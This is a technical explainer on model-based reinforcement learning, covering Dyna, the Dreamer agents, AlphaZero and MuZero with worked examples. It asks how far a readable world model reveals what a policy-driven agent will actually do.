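# Amortized policies in model-based agents: what a readable world model reveals when a learned policy acts

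## World model, policy and planner: who decides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, updates an internal state, and feeds that state to its policy. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that returns either an action or a probability for each available action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

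An agent can learn a policy from this loop alone, but only slowly. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, that strong methods of this kind need millions of frames, or many days of play, on the Atari video games, a standard benchmark. People reach the same performance in minutes. A robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube needed 100 years of simulated experience.

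Model-based agents try to learn more from each interaction by also learning how the world responds. Their central part is a world model, p(s′|s, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state s′ from the current state s and an action a. A reward predictor R(s, a) estimates the reward for that step. A value network V(s), or critic, estimates the total reward still to come from a state, usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The policy π(a|s) maps the state to probabilities over actions. The planner is a procedure and may have no learned parameters. It runs the world model forward under candidate actions, adds up the predicted rewards, and compares the totals.

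An agent can contain a world model, a policy and a planner, and it is not obvious which of them picks the action. Someone who finds a world model inside the agent has found a set of predictions, but whether those predictions influenced what the agent just did depends on how its designers connected the model to the action.

### Two uses of one model

In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model each time it has to choose an action. The simplest version, forward search, builds a tree of every action from the current state, every state that might follow, and so on to a fixed depth d. It adds up the predicted rewards along the branches and uses V to estimate the value of everything beyond the last level. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again. The number of paths grows as (|S| × |A|)^d, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number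 of actions, so three states and two actions give about 60 million paths at a depth of ten. DeepMind's game-playing agents AlphaZero and MuZero use a tree search that reduces this number by concentrating simulations on promising branches.

Even when a planner chooses the action, the model and rewards alone do not determine it. In an example from Murphy, two planners with the same model and rewards choose different actions. Going down gives a certain reward of 20. Going up leads, with equal chance, to one of two places. In one, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives nothing, and in the other these rewards are reversed. A planner that must fix both moves in advance values "up" at 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for observing where it is after the first move can always choose the second move that gives 30, so it values "up" at 30 and goes up.

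With decision-time planning, designers can train the world model on data without rewards, then redirect the agent by planning toward whatever reward function they choose. This makes the agent slower, since it has to search before every move.

In background planning, the agent simulates during training. It runs its current policy forward inside the world model and uses the imagined states and rewards to improve the policy. When the agent acts, the policy selects an action in a single pass, without simulation. The Dreamer agent works this way.

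The idea goes back to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, and to a family of designs that he named Dyna. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, described a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. The simplest member of the family keeps a table Q(s, a), which holds the estimated total reward for taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. It repeats four steps:

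1. Take the action with the highest entry in the table, with an occasional random one for exploration.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and nudge the entry toward what happened: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and η sets the size of the nudge.
3. Store the outcome in the world model.
4. Several times over, pick a state and action from past experience, look up in the world model what would follow, and apply the same nudge to that entry.

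Steps 2 and 4 apply the same formula to data from different sources. All the planning happens in step 4, and it affects the agent's behaviour only through the table. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton (1991) called this "compiling planning results" and described execution as fully reactive because "no planning intervenes between perception and action".

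*Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1991) guarantees that such a policy's actions will eventually be optimal, no matter how long a search the problem requires. Until then, they may differ from what planning would have chosen. The guarantee also covers only tasks small enough for a table. Larger tasks need a learned approximation in place of the table, and Sutton counted the capabilities of such approximations as a significant limitation of the approach. Today's agents use neural networks for their policies, so the guarantee does not cover them.

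Murphy gives a condition that makes the gap exact. Let J(π, M) be the total reward that policy π would collect if the world behaved as model M predicts. The policy agrees with the model, up to a margin ε, when J(π, M) ≥ J(π′, M) − ε for every alternative policy π′. If ε is close to zero, planning inside the model could add almost no predicted reward. The condition is specific to M, so a policy that meets it may miss it by a wide margin after the model learns something new. A companion condition requires the model to be accurate only for the states and actions that the policy produces. The model's predictions about states the agent never visits may therefore never have been tested against data.

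### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge's (2022) post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways a system can arrive at a good answer. A direct optimizer solves each case when it meets it. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved cases a function that maps a case to its solution, and from then on only evaluates that function. The term "amortized", which Millidge borrowed from Bayesian statistics, refers to spreading the computation used in learning over many later uses.

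In symbols, let x be a case, y a possible answer from the set A of available answers, and g(x) the answer that the system gives. For a direct optimizer,

g(x) = argmin over y ∈ A of L(x, y),

where L scores how bad y is as an answer to x. For an amortized optimizer,

g(x) = f(x; φ*), with φ* = argmin over φ of the average of error(y, f(x; φ)) over pairs (x, y) in a dataset D.

Both formulas contain a minimization. In the direct formula it runs for every new x, while in the amortized formula it runs only during training, over the network's parameters φ. For an agent, x is the current state, y is an action, and L is the negative of the predicted total reward. A planner computes the direct formula or an approximation to it, and a trained policy is the amortized function f.

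These versions follow a reader's comment on Millidge's post. Millidge defined direct optimization as a search for the parameters θ that minimize the mismatch between a distribution q(θ; x) and the joint distribution p(x, θ). The commenter objected that q covers only θ while p covers both θ and x, and proposed the posterior p(θ|x) instead. The correction makes the notation cleaner but gives the same answer, because the two versions differ by an amount that does not depend on θ. The simpler formulas apply to any choice, including which way to walk.

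Millidge's main claim is that direct and amortized optimizers behave differently in new situations. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a great deal of computation, while a network that learned chess by amortization would need to train on millions of games. With more computation, the search program can move arbitrarily far from anything it did before. The network can only extrapolate from its training data, so Millidge expects its behaviour to cluster around past behaviour. He also argues that a direct optimizer optimizes for reward, whereas a trained policy repeats and generalizes whatever led to reward in the past, and reward plays no role after training.

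If that is right, the best guide to what a policy will do is its training history. Millidge goes further and argues that researchers could in theory characterize an amortized agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations before they deploy it, because performance improves with scale along regular curves. He argues from principle and reports no experiment. One commenter raised a good objection, that those curves describe performance on data like the training data, and that nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations to measure performance in them.

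His claim also has a weakness. Amortized training determines how a network learns to give good answers, but the network may still compute them by searching internally. Millidge concedes this but thinks such search is unlikely to go far in current networks, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no built-in means of branching and looping. He also mentions a possible counterexample, which is that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent inside the network.

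One reader found him too confident about what search requires, because the space of feedforward networks is very large and language models imitate goal-seeking people well enough to suggest that they do something close to search internally. Another replied that training at such a scale could equally produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed without any search. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't rule out search, and behaviour alone will not settle the question. Murphy adds a theoretical result: an agent that can learn to achieve any multi-step goal in its environment must have implicitly learned a world model. A flexible enough policy may therefore contain its own world model, which need not match the one that people can read.

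### The hope in a readable world model

Millidge sees human planning as a process in which reinforcement-learning loops through deeper brain structures repeatedly query a world model in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. An AI built on similar lines would keep its world model separate from the mechanism that chooses its actions. This separation encourages the hope that people can oversee the agent by inspecting its world model. If the model has a structure they can read, with parts that stand for corridors, doors and payoffs, the hope is that they can see from it what the agent is trying to do.

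There is a sound argument for reading a pure planner's intentions from its world model. The planner's action follows from the model, the reward function and the search procedure, so anyone who can read all three can repeat the calculation and get the same action. Millidge makes a related point that, with a direct optimizer of unbounded power, the reward function is the only thing that matters and that people can control. He does not extend this to reading an agent's intentions from its model, and he expects near-term systems to be hybrids that rely mostly on amortization, which weakens the case for doing so. The argument fails once a learned policy chooses the action, because the model shaped the policy earlier and we can't assume it still accounts for the choice.

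Part of the difficulty is that "intention" can mean three different things. It can mean what the agent will do next. It can mean the predicted outcome that the agent's choice depends on, so that a different prediction would have led to a different choice. It can also mean what the agent would pursue if circumstances changed, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether they can trust it. An answer that is correct for one of these meanings may be wrong for the others.

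### Two corridors

An agent stands at a fork in a hallway. Its world model predicts that the left corridor gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, and that the right corridor always gives 8. The left corridor's expected reward is 9, so a planner goes left. A policy trained in this model also goes left. A person who reads the model predicts "left" and is correct whether the planner or the policy acts.

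The world model then learns from new data, such as recordings of other visitors to the building, that the left corridor gives a reward with probability only 0.1. The policy has not yet been trained further.

| | Left, on average | Right | Planner goes | Policy goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | 9 | 8 | left | left |
| After the new data | 1 | 8 | right | left |

The planner immediately switches to going right, but the policy still goes left, so a person reading the model wrongly predicts "right". Under the agreement condition above, the policy falls short of the best alternative by 7 out of a possible 8.

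If the agent's intention is what it will do next, it intends to go left, and the world model gives the wrong answer. If its intention is the outcome its choice depends on, the model no longer contains one, because the policy would take the same turn even if someone changed the left corridor's predicted payoff to zero or a thousand. If its intention is what it would pursue under other circumstances, the answer depends on whether those circumstances include more training. With more training, the agent will come to prefer the right corridor, as though it had wanted the larger payoff all along. Without it, the agent will go left whatever the payoffs.

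How long the mistake lasts depends on the training schedule. Suppose a Dyna agent uses a nudge size η of 0.1 and the model's average payoff as the target. The entry for "left" falls from 9 to 8.2 after one update and to 7.48 after two, which is below 8, so the agent turns right. If the agent practises ten cases per step, picked at random from 10,000 stored pairs of state and action, those two updates take about 2,000 steps on average. The delay is harder to calculate for a neural network, because an update for one situation also changes the network's answers in others.

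The planner's instant switch also depends on its search reaching the payoff. A planner that searches only to the entrance of each corridor relies on the value network to estimate the rest. If that network still values the left corridor at 9, the planner goes left too, even though its world model is up to date.

The table row before the change deserves as much suspicion as the row after it. The model's forecast was correct there, even though the policy never used the model to choose. Under ordinary conditions, a long run of correct forecasts can occur whether the model drives the agent's actions or was only used to train the policy. To tell these cases apart, researchers make the model and the policy disagree by changing the agent's goal or blocking its route, then watch what it does.

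## Dreamer: trained in imagination, acting without it

Dreamer is a family of agents that Danijar Hafner, now at Google DeepMind, and his collaborators have developed since 2019. All rely on background planning. The Dreamer papers call the resulting policy the actor.

PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same researchers, chose every action by searching through its world model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) compared it with the first Dreamer in *Dream to Control* and noted that both learn the same world model. The agents differ only in how they turn that model into actions. To tell which agent a model came from, someone would also need to know how the agent was trained and what code it runs at each step.

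### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer agents usually receive images, and a single image rarely shows everything that matters. In one of PlaNet's test tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, the cart can roll out of the camera's view, so the model needs a memory. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, designed the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) to supply one. In DreamerV3, the third generation, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give it six parts, where x is the image and a the action:

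- The sequence model updates the memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
- The encoder turns the current image into a compact code: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
- The dynamics predictor guesses that code from memory alone: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t).
- The reward head predicts the reward from h_t and z_t.
- The continuation head predicts, from the same two inputs, whether the episode goes on.
- The decoder reconstructs the image, again from h_t and z_t.

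The memory h_t is deterministic, while the code z_t is sampled from probabilities that the encoder outputs. Together they form the latent state s_t = (h_t, z_t), which is the actor's only input.

The encoder and the dynamics predictor produce the same kind of code, but only the encoder receives the current image. Once training has brought their outputs close together, the predictor's code can replace the encoder's, and the model can run forward for many steps without images.

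Hafner and colleagues tested whether the state needs both a deterministic and a random part by training PlaNet with only one of them on six control tasks. Without the random part, the agent did not learn. The deterministic part helped on every task, because a purely random state makes it hard to carry information over many steps. A purely deterministic model can also represent only one future, and a planner's search can easily exploit its errors.

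DreamerV3 trains all six parts together on recorded experience. One term of the loss trains the model to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. Another trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's codes. A third, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The last two terms switch off once the mismatch between the predictor and the encoder falls below a small threshold, because otherwise the model could make its codes trivially predictable by leaving out most of the image.

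When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping DreamerV3's codes, they found that performance depended mainly on reconstructing the input rather than on predicting reward and value. This helps people who want to read the model, because its codes describe the scene in general and the decoder can turn them back into pictures. But it also means that the codes contain a great deal that may not affect the agent's choices.

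### Fifteen imagined steps and a critic

The first Dreamer begins with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode in the real environment, which it adds to its stored experience. In each update, the agent samples recorded sequences, trains the world model on them, and starts imagined rollouts from the latent states it computed for those sequences.

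In a rollout, the actor samples an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. The reward and continuation heads then score the new state. The cycle repeats for 15 steps and takes little computation because it produces no images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) reports that DreamerV2, the second generation, runs 2,500 such rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor.

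DreamerV3's imagined rollouts last 15 steps, which is three quarters of a second in the video game Minecraft, where it acts 20 times a second. Hafner's group tests its agents on finding a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, so no single rollout comes close to covering the route from chopping wood to mining a diamond. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 nevertheless gives a reward 333 steps away more than a third of its full weight. The critic therefore has to estimate the total reward that the actor will collect after the rollout ends.

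The λ-return combines the imagined rewards with the critic's estimates. It works backwards from the end of the rollout:

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) + λ R_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, γ is the discount factor, v is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the last step, the square brackets contain only the critic's estimate. The weight λ, which Dreamer sets to 0.95, controls how much the return relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state. This equation follows the indexing in the DreamerV2 paper. The DreamerV3 paper prints the critic's estimate for the current state where this equation uses the estimate for the next state.

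Take a rollout of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The critic values the second, third and fourth states at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and the episode does not end. The returns are:

- R_3 = 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18
- R_2 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 1.18) ≈ 1.04
- R_1 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.04) ≈ 0.91

With λ at 0, the first return would be 0.45, the critic's discounted estimate for the second state. With λ at 1, it would be 0.96, because it would include every imagined reward and use the critic's estimate only at the end. Training moves the critic's estimates toward these returns, so the estimate for the second state rises from 0.5 toward 1.04. Later rollouts that end in that state will use the higher value. This is how a reward can influence decisions hundreds of steps earlier even though each rollout is short.

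In DreamerV3, the critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number, since the same state can lead to very different outcomes. It also trains on recorded rewards, with a smaller weight, because the reward head is unreliable in some environments.

### How the actor learns from the return

The Dreamer generations differ most in how they use the return to update the actor. In the first Dreamer, the return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on imagined states, which depend on the actor's actions. Neural networks compute each step, so the training procedure can backpropagate through the world model to calculate how a small change in an action would change the return. It then uses this gradient to adjust the actor so that the return increases.

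DreamerV3 uses a method called Reinforce, which does not need the gradient through the model. It treats the return as a score for an action that the actor has already sampled. The actor's loss is

−Σ_t [ (R_t − v(s_t)) / max(1, S) × log π(a_t | s_t) + η H(π) ]

R_t − v(s_t) is the advantage, the amount by which the rollout's return exceeded the critic's estimate. A positive advantage makes the sampled action more likely in that state, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. S is the spread between high and low returns, and it keeps large rewards from producing huge updates. H is the entropy of the actor's probabilities, and rewarding it with a small weight η of 0.0003 encourages the actor to keep trying different actions.

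In the worked example, the advantage is 1.04 − 0.5 = 0.54 for the action in the second state and 1.18 − 0.7 = 0.48 for the action in the third. If S is below 1, these advantages are the weights, and both actions become more likely.

DreamerV2, which came between the two designs, has a loss that can mix both methods. Hafner and colleagues found that Reinforce worked much better on Atari games, while gradients through the model worked much better for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot. They described Reinforce as unbiased but noisy, and gradients through the model as less noisy but biased. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for every kind of action.

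The switch affects how much of the world model's content can reach the actor. The first Dreamer trains its actor using the world model's predictions of how each action affects what follows. In DreamerV3, the actor learns from imagined states and one score for each sampled action. The reason an action scored well, such as a door opening or an enemy dying, influences the actor only through that score.

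Under either method, a change in the world model does not affect the actor until new rollouts pass through the relevant states. DreamerV3 reduces this delay by putting fresh experience into its training batches first and filling the rest with random older sequences. On Atari, however, it still makes only one training update for every 128 steps, so the gap in the two-corridor example could also occur in DreamerV3.

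### One real time step

When a trained DreamerV3 agent plays, each step runs as follows:

1. A new image x_t arrives. The agent still holds the previous memory, code and action.
2. The sequence model combines these three into the new memory h_t.
3. The encoder computes the code z_t from the memory and the image.
4. The actor maps the latent state (h_t, z_t) to a probability for each action, and the agent samples one.
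5. The environment carries out the action.

Hafner and colleagues state that the agent samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". To choose an action, it uses only two of the six parts of its world model, the encoder and the sequence model, which serve as perception and memory. It does not use the dynamics predictor, the reward and continuation heads, the decoder or the critic. The sequence model does take one step forward, but this only updates the memory from the previous moment to the present, so the agent does not simulate the future.

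This limits what an inspector can record at the moment of action.

| Quantity | Status when the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Memory h_t and code z_t | Computed, and the action depends on them |
| Probability of each action | Computed, and the agent samples from it |
| Reconstructed image, predicted reward, chance that the episode continues | Not needed, but an inspector can compute them from the latent state |
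| Critic's estimate for the current state | Not needed, but an inspector can compute it |
| Mismatch between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's guess | Not needed, but an inspector can compute it as a measure of surprise |
| Alternative actions with their predicted outcomes | Does not exist |
| A plan, or a future state that the agent is aiming for | Does not exist as a separate object |

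The quantities in the middle of the table are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the critic's estimate rises as a Minecraft agent turns toward a cave. The rise means that, in training, states like this one tended to come before reward. The actor never receives the critic's estimate, so the rise does not show that the agent turned because of the cave. The critic also scores the whole state rather than each action, so its estimate does not show how turning left would have compared with turning right.

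An inspector can always start a rollout from the logged latent state and see where the actor goes inside the world model. The rollout may give a useful forecast if the model is accurate for those states, which is not guaranteed. But it is a new calculation, and the agent did no such rollout when it chose its action.

Inspectors should log the actor's probabilities along with the chosen action. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the actor's output, so about one action in a hundred is a random draw. An odd move that the actor gave almost no probability is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

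### What replaced PlaNet's planner

PlaNet leaves a much richer record. It has no actor or critic, and at each decision it uses the cross-entropy method to search for the best sequence of 12 actions. In each of ten rounds, the search samples 1,000 candidate sequences, runs them through the world model, adds up each one's predicted rewards, and keeps the best 100. Each new round samples sequences that resemble those 100. The agent takes the first action of the final average plan and starts the next search from scratch. Each decision therefore uses 120,000 predicted steps, and an inspector could log all of them, including the rejected sequences and their predicted rewards.

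This design was slow to train. In the comparison by Hafner and colleagues, PlaNet took 11 hours per million environment steps, while the first Dreamer took 3. PlaNet also ignored every reward beyond its 12-step horizon. The PlaNet paper had already suggested adding a value function to cover later rewards.

Dreamer addressed both problems. After five million steps on 20 control tasks, it averaged 823 points, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG, a strong agent that learns without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. With the same 20-step horizon, Dreamer did better than the competing methods on 16 tasks and tied on the other four.

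Dreamer introduced an actor and a critic at the same time, so these results do not show that an actor is better than a planner. An actor that Hafner and colleagues trained without a critic was shortsighted, like PlaNet, and both succeeded only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as walking. Much of the gain in score therefore seems to come from the critic, which a planner could also use to value the end of each candidate sequence, while the actor's clearest contribution is speed.

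Later comparisons are mixed. DreamerV3 outperforms MuZero, which searches using a learned value estimate, on the full set of Atari games with a fraction of the computing power. When play is limited to two hours, the record belongs to EfficientZero, which also searches when it acts. Hafner and colleagues caution that EfficientZero also resets game levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. The case for dropping the planner therefore depends more on computation and simplicity than on the quality of the decisions.

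### Dreamer 4 and the state of the family

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond, but by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced one. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which adds a transformer to the design, suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent memory may not retain information for long enough.

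Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaces the RSSM with a large transformer, the type of network behind language models. It learns in three phases from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

1. The world model learns to predict video, partly from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as obtaining an iron pickaxe, and to predict the rewards.
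3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts while the transformer stays frozen.

Murphy compares this recipe to the training of language models, which also starts with prediction on a large body of data and continues with reinforcement learning. Dreamer 4 never interacts with the real game during training. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. The diamond rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because Dreamer 4 had episodes twice as long but had to craft by mouse, without the shortcut commands DreamerV3 used.

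Dreamer 4 still acts through its policy network, and the paper's main text describes no search at run time. Several of its design choices change what an inspector can learn from it.

The task enters through special agent tokens, which can draw on the world model's internal representations, but the world model cannot draw on theirs. Hafner and colleagues did this so that the task could not distort the model's predictions. The world model therefore makes the same forecast for a given sequence of actions whether the task is to mine iron or to chop wood, and it holds no trace of the agent's current goal. An inspector can find the goal more easily in the task signal, although that signal shows what the operators asked for and not what the policy learned to do in response.

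Training can also pull the policy away from the plan that would score best in the model. During the third phase, a penalty keeps it close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players. Some of its actions may therefore reflect what people did in the recordings, even where the world model and reward head would predict more reward for a different action. The update rule, called PMPO, also uses only the sign of the advantage. In the worked example, advantages of 0.54 and 0.48 would count equally, and so would an advantage of 100. The strength of the policy's preference for an action is therefore a poor guide to how much reward the model predicted for it.

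Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 makes predictions that an inspector could log as a short forecast of the agent's behaviour. In the second phase, its policy and reward heads learn to predict the next eight actions and rewards as well as the current ones, which covers 0.4 seconds at 20 frames per second. These predictions are not a plan, since the agent compares no alternatives. They may also become outdated in the third phase, because the published loss for that phase trains only the current action.

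*MuDreamer* (2024) builds on DreamerV3 but trains the world model without reconstructing images. This may suit scenes full of irrelevant detail, but it makes the model harder to inspect because there is no trained decoder to turn its codes into pictures. DreamerV3 remains a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents it as representative of agents that learn in a latent world model.

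All four Dreamer generations from Hafner's group choose actions with the actor, but the design also allows a planner. PlaNet's search needs only a latent state, a way to predict the next one and a reward head, and DreamerV3 has all three when it acts. A developer could add the search without retraining or otherwise changing the world model, so an inspector has to read the action-selection code to find out whether a particular agent plans.

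## AlphaZero and MuZero: how prior and search share the choice

AlphaZero and MuZero search every time they act, so unlike Dreamer they leave a record of the alternatives they compared. But a policy network determines which alternatives they compare and how much they search each one.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which uses a single neural network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). For a position s, the policy prior p gives a probability for every move, and v estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network begins with random parameters and learns only from games AlphaZero plays against itself.

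The search is a Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions from the current one, called the root, by repeating a short routine called a simulation. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move during training, each with four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
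2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network computes p and v for the new position, and p becomes the prior for the moves that start there.
4. Backup: the program carries v back along the path and updates the statistics of every move on it.

Older programs evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses the network's estimate v instead. For each move, it stores a visit count N and an average value Q, and a new evaluation changes Q to (N × Q + v) / (N + 1). If a move has three visits and an average of 0.5, a new evaluation of 0.9 raises the average to 0.6.

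### The selection rule

For a move a in position s, the selection score is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the prior, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's second term shrinks each time the search visits that move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves.

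Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1. The prior gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. Simulations through A always return 0.1, and those through B always return 0.6. An unvisited move has a Q of 0, and N(s) starts at 1 because the visit that added the position to the tree counts.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | A |
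| 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | A |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.49 | B |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.86 | B |
| 12 | 0.56 | 0.70 | B |

The first five simulations all go to A, the worse move. The sixth tries B and finds a return of 0.6, and the search stays with B through the twelfth, which leaves A with 5 visits and B with 7. AlphaZero plays the most visited move in matches, so it plays B. With a budget of nine simulations, it would have played A.

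The delay grows quickly as the prior becomes more lopsided. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, the search first tries B at simulation 261, and B overtakes A in visits only at simulation 521. If A returned 0.5 instead of 0.1, the search would first try B at simulation 2,695, so a search of 800 simulations would never try B, even if B were a forced win.

In the two-corridor example from the first section, the left corridor is worth 0.1 and the right corridor 0.8 after the new data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent has a tree search and an outdated prior that still gives "left" 0.99. It goes left with 50 simulations, as a policy acting alone would, but right with 800, as a planner would, provided that the search reaches the payoffs. The world model is the same in both cases, so someone reading it could not tell from it alone which way the agent will go.

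In practice, a search needs a strong prior because it cannot examine everything. Go has 362 possible moves, counting the pass, so 800 simulations spread evenly would give each move about two visits. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searches 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the champion program it defeated, searches 70 million. They attribute AlphaZero's success to its network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines.

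### How the search trains the prior

While it trains, AlphaZero picks each move at random in proportion to the visit counts. For every position it stores the search probabilities π, which are each move's share of the visits, and the eventual result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the value estimate toward the result of the game. The second term is smallest when the prior equals the visit shares.

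In the example, the search turns a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B into visit shares of 0.42 and 0.58. If training moves the prior all the way to these shares, a second search of twelve simulations would try B first and give it ten visits, so the next target for B would be 0.83. B's probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.58 to 0.83, even though each move returns the same value in both searches. The policy has amortized the search, so each search starts from the result of earlier ones.

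Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this scheme expert iteration. The tree search is the expert, which finds strong moves slowly, one position at a time. The network is the apprentice, which imitates the expert and generalizes to positions the expert never searched. The improved network then guides the next searches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as a policy improvement operator that looks several steps ahead, whereas classical policy iteration looks one step ahead.

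Anthony and colleagues tested their version on Hex, a board game in which players race to connect opposite sides. A search that used the apprentice's probabilities as a prior won 97% of its games against the same search without them, although consulting the network made each simulation take twice as long. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

They also compared two ways to train the apprentice. One apprentice learned to predict the move that the search chose, and the other learned the share of visits that the search gave each move, as AlphaZero does. Both failed to predict the search's chosen move in about 47% of positions, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, or a score of roughly 57% against the first. Training on visit shares penalizes a mistake less when the search visited two moves about equally often, so it focuses the apprentice on positions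 where the choice matters more. Counting how often a policy disagrees with its planner is therefore a poor measure of the policy–planner gap. Murphy's condition is better because it compares the total rewards that the two would collect, which don't change when they choose different but equally good moves.

The loop can also entrench a mistake. With priors of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, and 50 simulations, every visit goes to A. The training target is then 1 for A and 0 for B, so training pushes the prior further toward A. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root during training, so that search may try neglected moves. It does not add noise deeper in the tree, where search can still miss a strong reply with a low prior. Anthony and colleagues instead use a selection formula that tries every move at the root at least once.

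### The search as a compromise with the prior

DeepMind's designers built the selection rule by hand, and it is not obvious what the rule optimizes. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the solution to a well-defined problem. The problem is to find the probabilities y over moves that maximize

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y), with λ = c √N / (|A| + N)

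N is the number of simulations so far and |A| is the number of moves. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y departs from the prior P. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as y approaches zero for a move with nonzero prior probability. The search therefore balances high values against closeness to the prior, and λ scales the penalty for departing from it.

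The penalty weakens with more simulations. In the two-move example, λ falls from 0.31 after six simulations to 0.035 after 800. This is why a search often needs many simulations to override the prior.

The exact solution is y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After six simulations in the example, the visits are 5 to 1 in favour of A, but the exact solution gives B 59%. After twelve, it gives B 66%, while B has 58% of the visits. The visit counts lag behind the exact solution because each simulation can add only one visit.

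To measure the effect of this lag, Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero that played the Atari game Ms. Pacman. With five simulations per move, their version learned faster and scored much higher than the original. With 24 or more, the two versions performed about equally well. An inspector should therefore be careful with visit counts from short searches, since they may not yet reflect the values in the same tree.

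The formula also has a limit that a larger budget does not remove. Q(a) is set to 0 as a placeholder for any move the search has never tried. In the lopsided example, the formula uses 0 as B's value for the first 260 simulations, even though B returns 0.6. The formula balances the prior against the values the search has collected, but the prior influenced which values those are.

### Rules and hidden states

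AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game, which its programmers supplied. The program uses them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognize and score finished games. Anyone who knows chess can check any position in the search tree.

But the rules contain no information about what the player is trying to do. If someone trained AlphaZero with the sign of the result reversed, it would learn to lose, but its world model would be the same. The strategy lies in the network, and DeepMind trained a separate one for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same design learned both games.

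MuZero has to learn its model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the network into three functions:

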